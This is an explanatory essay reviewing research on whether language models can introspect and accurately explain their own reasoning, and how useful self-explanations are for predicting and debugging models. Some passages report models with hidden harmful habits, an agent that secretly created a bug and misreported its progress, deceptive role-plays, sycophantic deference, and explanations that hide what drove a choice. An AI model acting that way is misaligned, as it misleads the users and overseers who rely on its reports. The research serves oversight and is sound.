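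In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed the experiments that followed Lindsey's and repeated several of their set-ups on a wide range of models. He also tested how far other explanations could account for the results, and whether models deny having thoughts because of how they see themselves as AI systems. A model that has learned to say that AIs have no thoughts may answer "no" regardless of what it has detected. Lindsey saw signs of this too, since some older Claude models did better in versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests.

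Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks the other explanations account for much of what looks like introspection. He concludes that they generally undermine the case for introspection. His conclusion depends partly on his assumption that we shouldn't expect ordinary training to produce introspection. Someone who did expect this could put more weight on results that the other explanations don't account for, such as Llama's ability to locate an injection.

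The review can't settle the question for the models most likely to introspect, because only the companies that make them can inject anything into their activations. Claude might detect injections for the same reasons as the open models, or it might have an ability that they lack. Shiller argues that researchers with access to such models now have to show that theirs are different. This is a fair demand. Following the experiments on open models, Anthropic could try to meet it by measuring how much injections change Claude's scores for "yes" on unrelated questions, and by testing whether Claude confuses injections with strange prompts.

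### From an injected concept to a reason

In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post about their Qwen experiment, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues write that if models can detect injected concepts, "it stands to reason" that they can access their naturally occurring activations too. This is plausible if a model detects an injection by reading the injected concept, but much less plausible if it only detects that something is unusual. For example, when a model reads the notes on an 82-year-old with pneumonia, it is normal for it to represent her age. A mechanism that responds only to anomalies would not detect that representation, even if her age decided the model's recommendation.

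A model that can identify every concept in its activations may still be unable to tell which ones affected its output. Suppose a model recommends admitting a patient to hospital. Her age and blood pressure might both be active in the model, even if only her age affected the recommendation. To identify its reason, the model would have to detect that the recommendation depended on her age. Concept injection doesn't test this ability, because it tests only whether a model can detect that a concept is present.

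Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" comes closer, because injecting the concept into Claude's earlier activations led Claude to say that it had meant to write the word. Claude's access to its earlier state was enough to change its answer about whether it had meant the word, but it still made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. In one case it found the explanation so odd that it took it back.

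Researchers could test a model's knowledge of its reasons more directly by injecting the reasons. Suppose a model would send a patient home, but researchers get it to recommend admission by injecting the concept of old age in some trials and of low oxygen in others. They then stop injecting and ask why it recommended admission. The notes and the recommendation are the same in both cases, so an observer who read them could only guess which concept was injected. The model should name age in the first case and oxygen in the second. It should also not name age when researchers inject that concept for a patient it would have admitted anyway for another reason. Otherwise, it may just be repeating whichever concept they made more prominent.

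## What training models to explain themselves achieves

Developers usually train a model's explanations on human text and human ratings, and neither depends on how the model reached its answer. Some researchers instead work out the right explanation independently and train the model to give it. To do this, they use an interpretability tool, which examines the model's activations, or a behavioural test, such as removing a hint to see whether the answer changes.

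### Training on the results of experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used both sources. They ran experiments on a model, turned each result into a question with a correct answer, and trained a copy of the model to give those answers. Training minimised the average of

−log p(E | q)

where p(E | q) is the probability that the copy answers question q with the correct explanation E. There were three kinds of question:

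- What sort of text activates a particular pattern? If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" do, the answer is city names.
- How would the model's answer change if researchers replaced some of its activations with those from another text?
- How would its answer to a multiple-choice question change if they removed a hint such as "Hint: A"?

The table shows how often different models gave a completely correct answer about Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on new questions of the second and third kinds.

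| Model doing the explaining | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6 percent of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer in about half. Llama had the same training as Qwen but scored lower, which suggests that Qwen has an advantage in explaining itself.

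That advantage may come from the explaining model's similarity to the model it describes. When Li and colleagues had several models describe activation patterns in Llama 3.1 8B, its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64. The larger model reached 74 after the researchers fitted a conversion between the two models' activations. The researchers trained a copy of the model to explain the unchanged original, so they acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense.

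### Reporting preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five ways, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight wᵢ between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher total

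w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where xᵢ is the option's value for attribute i. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights.

The researchers asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' guesses correlated at 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not explain this result.

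Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to state the correct weights for half the characters. Their reports about the other half improved to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best known result for people, about 0.80. For new characters, the models relied on preferences they already had, and their reports about these also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. But those preferences were probably closer to common sense, so an outsider might have guessed them.

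A model's accurate reports about itself may not come from the process they describe. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that training a model to take risks could also teach it the fact "I am risk-seeking". If it stopped taking risks, it might still say it was risk-seeking. Singh and colleagues suggest that, with Macbeth's preferences, the model might likewise be recalling a fact about itself instead of monitoring how it chooses.

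Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the difference in the model's internal structure. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices like Macbeth's and compared two stages of training. At the first stage, the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By the second stage, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

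Between the two stages, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model could now use it in whatever later processing puts information into words. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to choose but not to report. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, so that it had to store the preferences early, its reports became much more accurate.

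They also built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate reporter in each. For every model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing (a list of numbers a) and to reporting (a list b), and compared the two lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This measure would be 1 if the contributions had exactly the same pattern. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, which is evidence that accurate reports tend to rely on some of the same mechanisms as the choices they describe.

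### Explanations that follow the model's behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can change how it behaves, so the explanations it is learning may go out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens when nobody updates them:

1. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and wrote an explanation of each result, such as "the response would change to B".
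2. They trained the model on these explanations, with a penalty for changing its ordinary answers. The quantity to minimise was the error in its explanations plus λ times the change in its answers, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
3. They recorded the trained model's answers. Some had changed despite the penalty.
4. They asked the model, on new questions, how its answer would change without the hint, and compared its explanations with both its old and its current behaviour.

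Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B either way. An explanation based on the old behaviour would say that the hint matters, but it no longer does. When the old and current behaviour conflicted in this way, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79 percent of the time. The figure was 82 percent for questions about whether a story's framing affected the model's moral judgement, and 63 percent for questions about whether a user's stated role affected its refusals. The researchers call this match between explanations and current behaviour introspective coupling.

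Nothing in the training explanations indicated which answers had changed, so a model that had memorised them, or learned the general pattern behind them, should have described the old behaviour. To test whether the new behaviour was just easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain it. The copy was right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with about 88 percent for the model explaining itself.

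When all the explanations came from Llama 3.1 8B, which had behaved like Qwen in only 53 percent of cases, Qwen's accuracy fell to 69 percent, but it still described itself better than it described Llama or its own earlier version. In another test, the researchers taught Qwen answers to nonsense questions without giving it any explanations of those answers. In 90.5 percent of cases, it correctly explained how a hint affected its answer.

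Guo and colleagues also replaced activations at many points in the model. After training, replacements that shifted the model's answers shifted its explanations by similar amounts. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.89, compared with 0.20 before training. This suggests that the explanations had come to depend on some of the same processing as the answers.

Coupling didn't appear without the penalty. The model's answers changed much more, and its explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its current behaviour. When the researchers varied the share of training explanations that were true of the current model, coupling appeared at 70 percent but not at 60 percent. Plausibly, when most of the explanations are true, the model can learn to give them by drawing on its own behaviour. But varying the learning rate produced some evidence against this account, and Guo and colleagues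 consider it incomplete.

The task was also easier than answering an open "why?" because the researchers named the hint, so the model didn't have to find the influence itself. It might have worked out what it would answer without the hint and compared that with its actual answer. That comparison would still show whether the hint mattered, which is a fact about what caused the answer.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to teach a more general form of self-description. They made hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B with known habits, such as playing down fire risks, and trained a single add-on that makes each variant describe its own habit. Every variant uses the same add-on, so it can't succeed by always producing the same description. They tested it on 56 other models that researchers had trained to hide a harmful habit. An AI investigator identified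 the habit 59 percent of the time with the add-on and 53 percent with the next-best tool. In related work, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to "confess" their shortcomings.

### Training the chain of thought

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to reveal in their reasoning what influenced their answers. They added a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. A second model read the first model's chain of thought and predicted what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its chain of thought until the prediction was right. Hase and Potts then trained the first model to produce chains of thought like those that led to correct predictions and to avoid those that misled the second model.

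A model could reveal every influence by always claiming to have followed the cue, so Hase and Potts used a score that penalises false claims:

score = √(share of real influences detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly identified)

A model that always claimed an influence would score zero. The score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rose by 31 to 48 points, depending on the subject. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected 87 percent of real influences, up from 12 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent.

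In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and said she thought it wasn't. The trained model wrote that it would normally say yes but would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". Because the model wrote this explanation before answering, the explanation may have helped cause the deference it describes. If so, it is accurate partly because the model acted on it, much as people can know their reasons by making up their minds.

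The improvement was narrow. When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on cues in favour of an answer, its score rose from 34 to 72, but when they trained it on cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, its score rose only from 53 to 57. They also trained gpt-oss-120b on more varied changes to the question, such as asking about a different mixture of substances. This made its answers about 2 points easier to predict, and on two of four datasets the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better chains of thought. Training on cues didn't help with these other changes, and training on the other changes didn't help with cues, although a general ability to recognise one's reasons should have carried over.

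### Training what a model would say if interrupted

Training a model to say different things can also change what it does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues proposed that models reason with concepts they are ready to put into words. If so, changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to comment. They tested this with counterfactual reflection training.

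Researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin 10,000 tasks, stopped it partway through each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They showed the model relevant principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and had it reply with a reflection on them. They then removed the principles and trained the model only on these replies, so it never practised doing the tasks more honestly.

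In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on the progress of an AI agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. Across 27 such cases, the model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to win higher fees, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

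Using the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more prominent in the trained model's activations. When they suppressed the patterns for such words, dishonesty in the bug reports rose back to 0.22, while the original model's score did not change. Suppression also raised deception scores in the role-plays, to 0.23 for the trained model and 0.48 for the original, so part of that effect was not specific to the training.

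These results show that what a model would say about a situation and what it does in that situation can have a common cause, but not that the model's explanations became more accurate. The training replies came from the constitution and included no record of why the model had acted as it did. A model could learn from them to talk about honesty without learning to explain why it had faked a bug.

### Li's definition of an introspective model

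Belinda Li, who worked on both the training experiments of 2025 and introspective coupling, proposes a standard that covers both directions. In *Introspective Interpretability* (2026), she calls a model introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency". One copy of her post bears the date February 2024, but its own citation gives February 2026, and it discusses work from 2025. Her example is a model that diagnoses patients:

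- **Self-consistency:** The model's explanations accurately describe its behaviour or internal workings. If it follows a user's suggestion against the clinical evidence, it says so.
- **Causality:** A change in behaviour changes the explanation, and the reverse. If developers train the model to ignore users' suggestions, it stops reporting their influence. If they train it to say that it relies only on symptoms, it starts to do so.
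- **Privileged access:** The model explains itself better than another model could with the same training, the same computing power and access to its inputs and outputs.

Introspective coupling is evidence that changes in a model's behaviour can change its explanations, and reflection training is evidence that the effect can also run in the other direction. Li accepts that it may be impossible to guarantee a causal link between behaviour and explanations under every kind of change, since some training could damage the mechanism that produces the explanations.

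Only the first direction bears on knowledge. If a doctor says she ignores patients' suggestions and then starts ignoring them, her behaviour now matches her statement, but the statement was false when she made it. Li has a good practical reason to want both directions, since she hopes that users could correct a model through its explanations. But a model could know its reasons without changing its behaviour to fit what it says about them.

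### Knowledge or better imitation

A self-description learned from examples can be more than imitation, depending on what it is based on once the speaker has learned to give it. Children learn to say "my tooth hurts" from other people, but they can still know that their tooth hurts.

If Qwen's explanations express beliefs, its 88 percent accuracy gives it a reasonable claim, by a reliability standard of knowledge, to know whether a hint affected its answer. But reliability in one area doesn't extend to others. Hase and Potts's Qwen model could have a claim to know when a cue had led it to choose an answer, but a much weaker claim to know when a cue had led it to reject one.

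A model could explain itself reliably just by having stored a true sentence about itself. A stricter test is whether the explanation would have changed if the reason had. The coupling experiments come close to this test, because the model's explanations usually changed when its behaviour did. This is good evidence of more than imitation for hints and moral judgements, but the evidence is weaker for refusals, where the figure was 63 percent.

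Song and colleagues' privileged-access standard is harder to meet because it compares the model with any outsider who uses no more computation. Qwen did better than Llama and a fresh copy of itself, but an outsider can also ask Qwen the question with and without the hint and compare the answers, without training another model. The researchers found the correct explanations this way. It takes two short runs, so asking Qwen to explain itself saves little, if any, computation. Similarly, Atkinson and colleagues estimated each character's preferences from 16 choices, but averaged 24 reports to get the model's own account.

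So trained models have an advantage over some other explainers, but researchers have not shown an advantage over an outsider who can easily test the models. The models' explanations could still express knowledge, because knowledge doesn't require privileged access.

It is still hard to tell which kind of explanation a particular model is giving. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter whose choices and reports share few internal mechanisms might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe. Their similarity measure can distinguish groups of models, but it can't yet identify a correct confabulator because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped. They don't treat a low score as strong evidence against a model.

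## How well self-explanations help people predict and debug models

An accurate explanation can help people predict what a model will do even if it didn't come from the process that produced the model's answer. Suppose a hospital's model recommends admitting a patient and gives her age as the reason, and it would in fact send home a younger patient with the same symptoms. A doctor who believes the explanation will correctly predict the recommendation for the younger patient. Simulatability measures how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to counterfactual inputs.

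### Measuring the gain

An observer can often predict a model's answer from common sense, or from its answer to the original question. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers compare predictions made with and without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement that was possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

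NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error:

NSG = (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33, or 33 percent

An NSG of 100 percent means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means that they made predictions worse. The score can make a small benefit look large when observers were already accurate. A rise in accuracy from 94 to 96 percent gives the same NSG as a rise from 70 to 80 percent, about 33 percent, although it adds only 2 correct predictions in every 100 instead of 10.

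### Predicting the answers of 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered two-choice questions in seven areas. They had to decide, for example, whether a patient had diabetes, whether an employee would soon leave a company, and whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.

For six of the areas, the researchers paired each question with another real record that differed in one or two details. They used real records because invented ones can describe impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. For the crash dilemmas, they generated the pairs themselves. They used 1,000 pairs from each area, or 7,000 in total.

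The explanations helped five AI models, acting as observers, predict all 18 models. They raised the observers' average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11 to 37 percent. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, an NSG of 35 percent. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest NSG, but the most capable models didn't have the highest. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had an NSG of 37 percent, compared with 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

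These results are more encouraging than those of Mayne, Kearns and colleagues in 2025, who found that models usually failed to identify the smallest change that would alter their own answers. But the new task requires less precision, because an explanation can help an observer without identifying that change.

Some of the gain came from correcting a bias in the observers, who too often expected a changed detail to change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases without the explanation and 12 to 20 percent with it. An explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer sound well supported, without teaching the observer anything about the model's reasons. Better observers also gained less, with Gemini 3 Flash improving from 79.4 to 84.2 percent and Qwen3-32B from 65.0 to 76.9 percent.

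NSG also varied widely by subject. It was 43 percent for diabetes but only 6 percent for the crash dilemmas, where the explanations of some small models made predictions worse (Gemma 3 12B scored −30 percent). Anyone planning to rely on a model's explanations would therefore need to test them on the kind of question the model will answer.

A model's stated confidence may help users decide which explanations to rely on. When Claude Opus 4.5's stated confidence was high, its explanations improved predictions by 16.8 points, compared with 8.9 points when it was medium. The other proprietary models showed the same pattern. Across all 18 models, however, high confidence did not mean the answer was more likely to be correct.

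### Explanations that misled every observer

In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 6 to 9 percent for the leading ones. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which may be too harsh for some of them, because the count includes any cases where the observers would also have been wrong without the explanation.

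In one example, a self-driving car's brakes had failed. It could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. The two groups had the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that "maintaining the current trajectory" is generally better than swerving into a crossing. The researchers then swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men in the crossing. GPT-5.2 should have continued again by the principle it had cited, but it chose to swerve.

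Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and also cited a principle of inaction. Both models chose the men's deaths each time, and neither explanation mentioned sex. The researchers collected only one answer to each question, so chance could explain either switch, but it is less likely to explain both.

The misleading explanations generally didn't seem to result from models hiding social bias, though. When models predicted people's incomes, highly misleading explanations were 1.6 times as common if the paired records differed in education, but no more common if they differed in race, sex or age. For breast cancer, misleading explanations were most associated with whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models have trouble describing how they use details that require expert knowledge.

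Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the problem. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that a perfect observer, who always predicts the model's most common answer to each question, would reach an NSG of 78 percent. The real observers reached 36 percent.

### Replacing a model's explanation with another model's

Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict a model's behavior, even one written by another model with no knowledge of the first. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, NSG fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. Across the five families, NSG was 1.7 to 4.3 points higher with a model's own explanations.

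The 4.3-point advantage is measured in NSG, so the difference in accuracy is smaller. If observers are right 72 percent of the time without an explanation, the advantage adds about 0.28 × 4.3, or 1.2 percentage points, to their accuracy. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could also provide.

One example shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had joined recently, while Claude's emphasized that her salary and position were low for her age and education. The researchers then asked both models about an employee with a longer tenure and a postgraduate education. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly when given that model's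 own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged access. Some of it could come from the reasoning that many of the models write before they reply, but the Gemma models write none and still had an advantage. In a post about the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that models may simply have learned facts about themselves during training.

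A model could also have this advantage without knowing anything about itself. If Claude generally associates low pay with resignations, that association could shape both its explanation of one case and its answer to the next, even if the explanation did not draw on the computation behind the first answer. The replacement explanations were at a disadvantage because the other models had written them to explain their own answers rather than GPT-5.2's. The test doesn't rule out that an outsider who had studied many of GPT-5.2's answers and tried to explain them could match GPT-5.2's own explanations.

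### People as observers

AI observers may not learn the same things from an explanation as people do. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both kinds of observer in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight people saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without seeing its explanation and then with it.

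The explanations raised people's accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, an NSG of about 5 percent. With 700 predictions in each condition, a difference this small could well be due to chance. But people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than the gain in accuracy justified.

AI observers gained far more on the same kind of task, about 15 percentage points for the stronger one and 30 for the weaker one. They also agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60 percent of the time. These differences are a reason for caution about the gains Mayne and colleagues measured, since all the observers in that study were AI models.

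The participants' comments help explain why some explanations were useful and others weren't. People did well when GPT-4's explanation included a rule that applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible pupils free or cheap school lunches, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether few American students are guaranteed lunch. People did badly when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't addressed. Convincing but irrelevant details also misled some of them. One participant read that mail carriers' work is less dangerous than some other jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

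### Comparing kinds of explanation

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), the same researchers compared self-explanations with explanations from an outside method. They asked three small open models questions about short passages. A program then altered parts of each passage to find which ones most affected the answer, and reported those parts in a template sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Researchers call this kind of explanation a verbalized feature attribution.

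GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
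| After-the-fact explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by an AI model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The fixed sentences were more helpful than the rewritten versions, even though the rewrites were more fluent. Attributions also had an advantage that the scores don't measure. Unlike after-the-fact explanations, they were based on the program's tests of what affected the answer.

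Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but they also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage or the task, not about Llama. In one example, the chain included the statement that the passage did not mention a certain office, and the next question was when that office was founded. An observer could predict that the model would decline to answer without learning anything about how it reasons.

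Chains of thought are not always the most helpful explanations. Hong and Roth found almost no difference between them and after-the-fact explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models showed to users were more helpful than their chains of thought, which were over five times as long. A chain that works through a passage may help an observer predict the model's answer to the next question about it, but a short list of the factors that mattered may be more useful for predicting a diagnosis.

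### Testing an explanation while debugging

A developer who can rerun the model doesn't have to take its explanation on trust. She can treat it as a hypothesis:

1. Work out what the explanation predicts. If the model says it relied on a certain factor, changing that factor should change the answer.
2. Change the factor and leave everything else the same.
3. Run the original and the changed version several times each, because the model may vary its answers by chance.
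4. Keep the hypothesis if the answers change as predicted. Otherwise drop or revise it, and test other factors.

Changing one factor at a time makes it possible to tell which factor affected a model's answer. In one case from Mayne and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned over $50,000 and named her occupation as the main reason. It gave the opposite answer for a black, divorced executive whose other details were identical. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but because both changed, the test can't show which of them mattered.

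In this invented example, a hospital's model is sending home too many people with pneumonia, and a developer investigates one patient's case. The model says it recommended sending the patient home because her oxygen level was normal, at 96 percent. If that explanation is right, the model should recommend admission when the developer lowers the reading to 86 percent. The developer runs each version 20 times. The model recommends sending the patient home in 19 runs with the original reading and still does so in 17 with the lower one.

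The developer compares the two shares, p₁ and p₂, using the standard error of their difference over n runs each:

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The difference is 95 − 85 = 10 percentage points and the standard error is about 9, so it could easily be due to chance. She then looks through the notes for another cause and finds the sentence "She would much prefer to be at home." She removes it and tests both oxygen levels again.

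| Oxygen level | Runs recommending home, with the sentence | Runs recommending home, without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| 96% | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| 86% | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Without the sentence, lowering the oxygen level reduces the share of "home" recommendations by 80 percentage points, again with a standard error of about 9. The model uses the oxygen level, but the patient's stated preference overrides it. The developer would have missed this fault if she had accepted the explanation, and she might have concluded that the model ignores oxygen altogether if she had stopped after her first test.

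Her better hypothesis is now that a stated preference for home makes the model disregard a dangerous oxygen reading. To test this on other patients, she takes 40 more notes that report low oxygen and for which the model recommends admission. Adding the sentence about home changes the recommendation in 14 of them, compared with 1 when she adds an irrelevant sentence, "She arrived by taxi". She rewrites the model's instructions to put clinical danger before preference, then repeats the tests on new notes to see whether the change worked.

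The model's explanation was useful in this case because it suggested a test that exposed a fault the explanation had left out. The evidence came from the reruns, as it did for the alterations that Randl and colleagues checked.

Some tools apply a similar procedure to bugs in ordinary software. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) describes AutoSD, a system that has a language model propose and test hypotheses about a bug. AutoCodeSherpa itself explains a bug as a set of conditions that a computer can check. Self-explanations would be easier to test if models stated them this precisely, for example "I would recommend admission if her oxygen level were below 90 percent."

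### What happens when people use explanations

Clear explanations don't necessarily help people debug. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers received faulty Python code with either the standard error message or a version rewritten by a language model. They found the rewritten messages more readable and less mentally demanding, but did not reliably fix more errors or work faster with them. The messages explained faults in code, so the experiment did not test how well a model's explanations of its own answers help developers debug the model.

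Step-by-step explanations helped doctors in at least one experiment. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes how 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: on its own or with little explanation, as a list of five possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis on its own.

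GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (80 percent correct) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75 percent). The advantage of the reasoning remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It was not statistically significant when they considered only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but this excluded many cases where the AI's help had made the most difference.

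The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 percent for those who saw only the diagnosis. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses were misled much more often, following the first suggestion in 63 to 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong. The correctness of the explanation had little effect on whether radiologists followed the advice. The radiologists were also judging whether the reasoning was medically sound, which they could do without knowing whether GPT-4 had used it.

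Doctors can trust AI too much even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced. Explanations may add to this problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians, reports that some studies found over-reliance when explanations seemed highly reassuring or when time was short.

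In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who couldn't easily check the answers. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and showed them hard science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether each answer was right.

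| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. Chains of thought raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the standard error of a difference between two of them is about 7 points. This also makes the apparent benefit of hearing both sides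 uncertain.

Participants' opinions of the explanations are clearer evidence of over-trust. In 83 percent of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for the chain of thought. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered.

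## Whether usefulness can be judged without settling the philosophical question

The developer who found the fault in the hospital's model tested its explanation without asking whether the model reasons or knows its own reasons. An overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking what a model does, could treat all its self-explanations this way and ask only how reliably they indicate what the model will do. A driver uses a fuel gauge in the same way, relying on it as long as the needle moves with the level in the tank. Philosophers still disagree about what inference is in people, so an overseer who waited for them to settle the question for models might wait indefinitely.

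### Instruments and testimony

Philosophers distinguish beliefs based on instruments from beliefs based on testimony, which is what other people tell us. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) contrasts reading 26°C off a thermometer with asking a friend who the 39th president of the United States was. The thermometer doesn't have to understand temperature for its reading to justify a belief. On Ernest Sosa's account, a reading justifies a belief only if the instrument is reliable in the circumstances and the user has a good basis for assuming so, such as a record of good results.

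Most theories of testimony require a speaker to believe what she says, to intend to inform the listener, or to take responsibility for the truth of her words. An overseer would therefore have to settle much of the dispute about whether models have minds before accepting a model's statement "I relied on the patient's age" as testimony.

Iizuka amends Sosa's account because an instrument can be useful without ever being right. If a clock always runs ten minutes fast, its owner can subtract ten minutes and know the time, but nobody can learn the time from a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. An instrument needs stability, meaning a constant relation between its output and the world, and its user has to know what that relation is.

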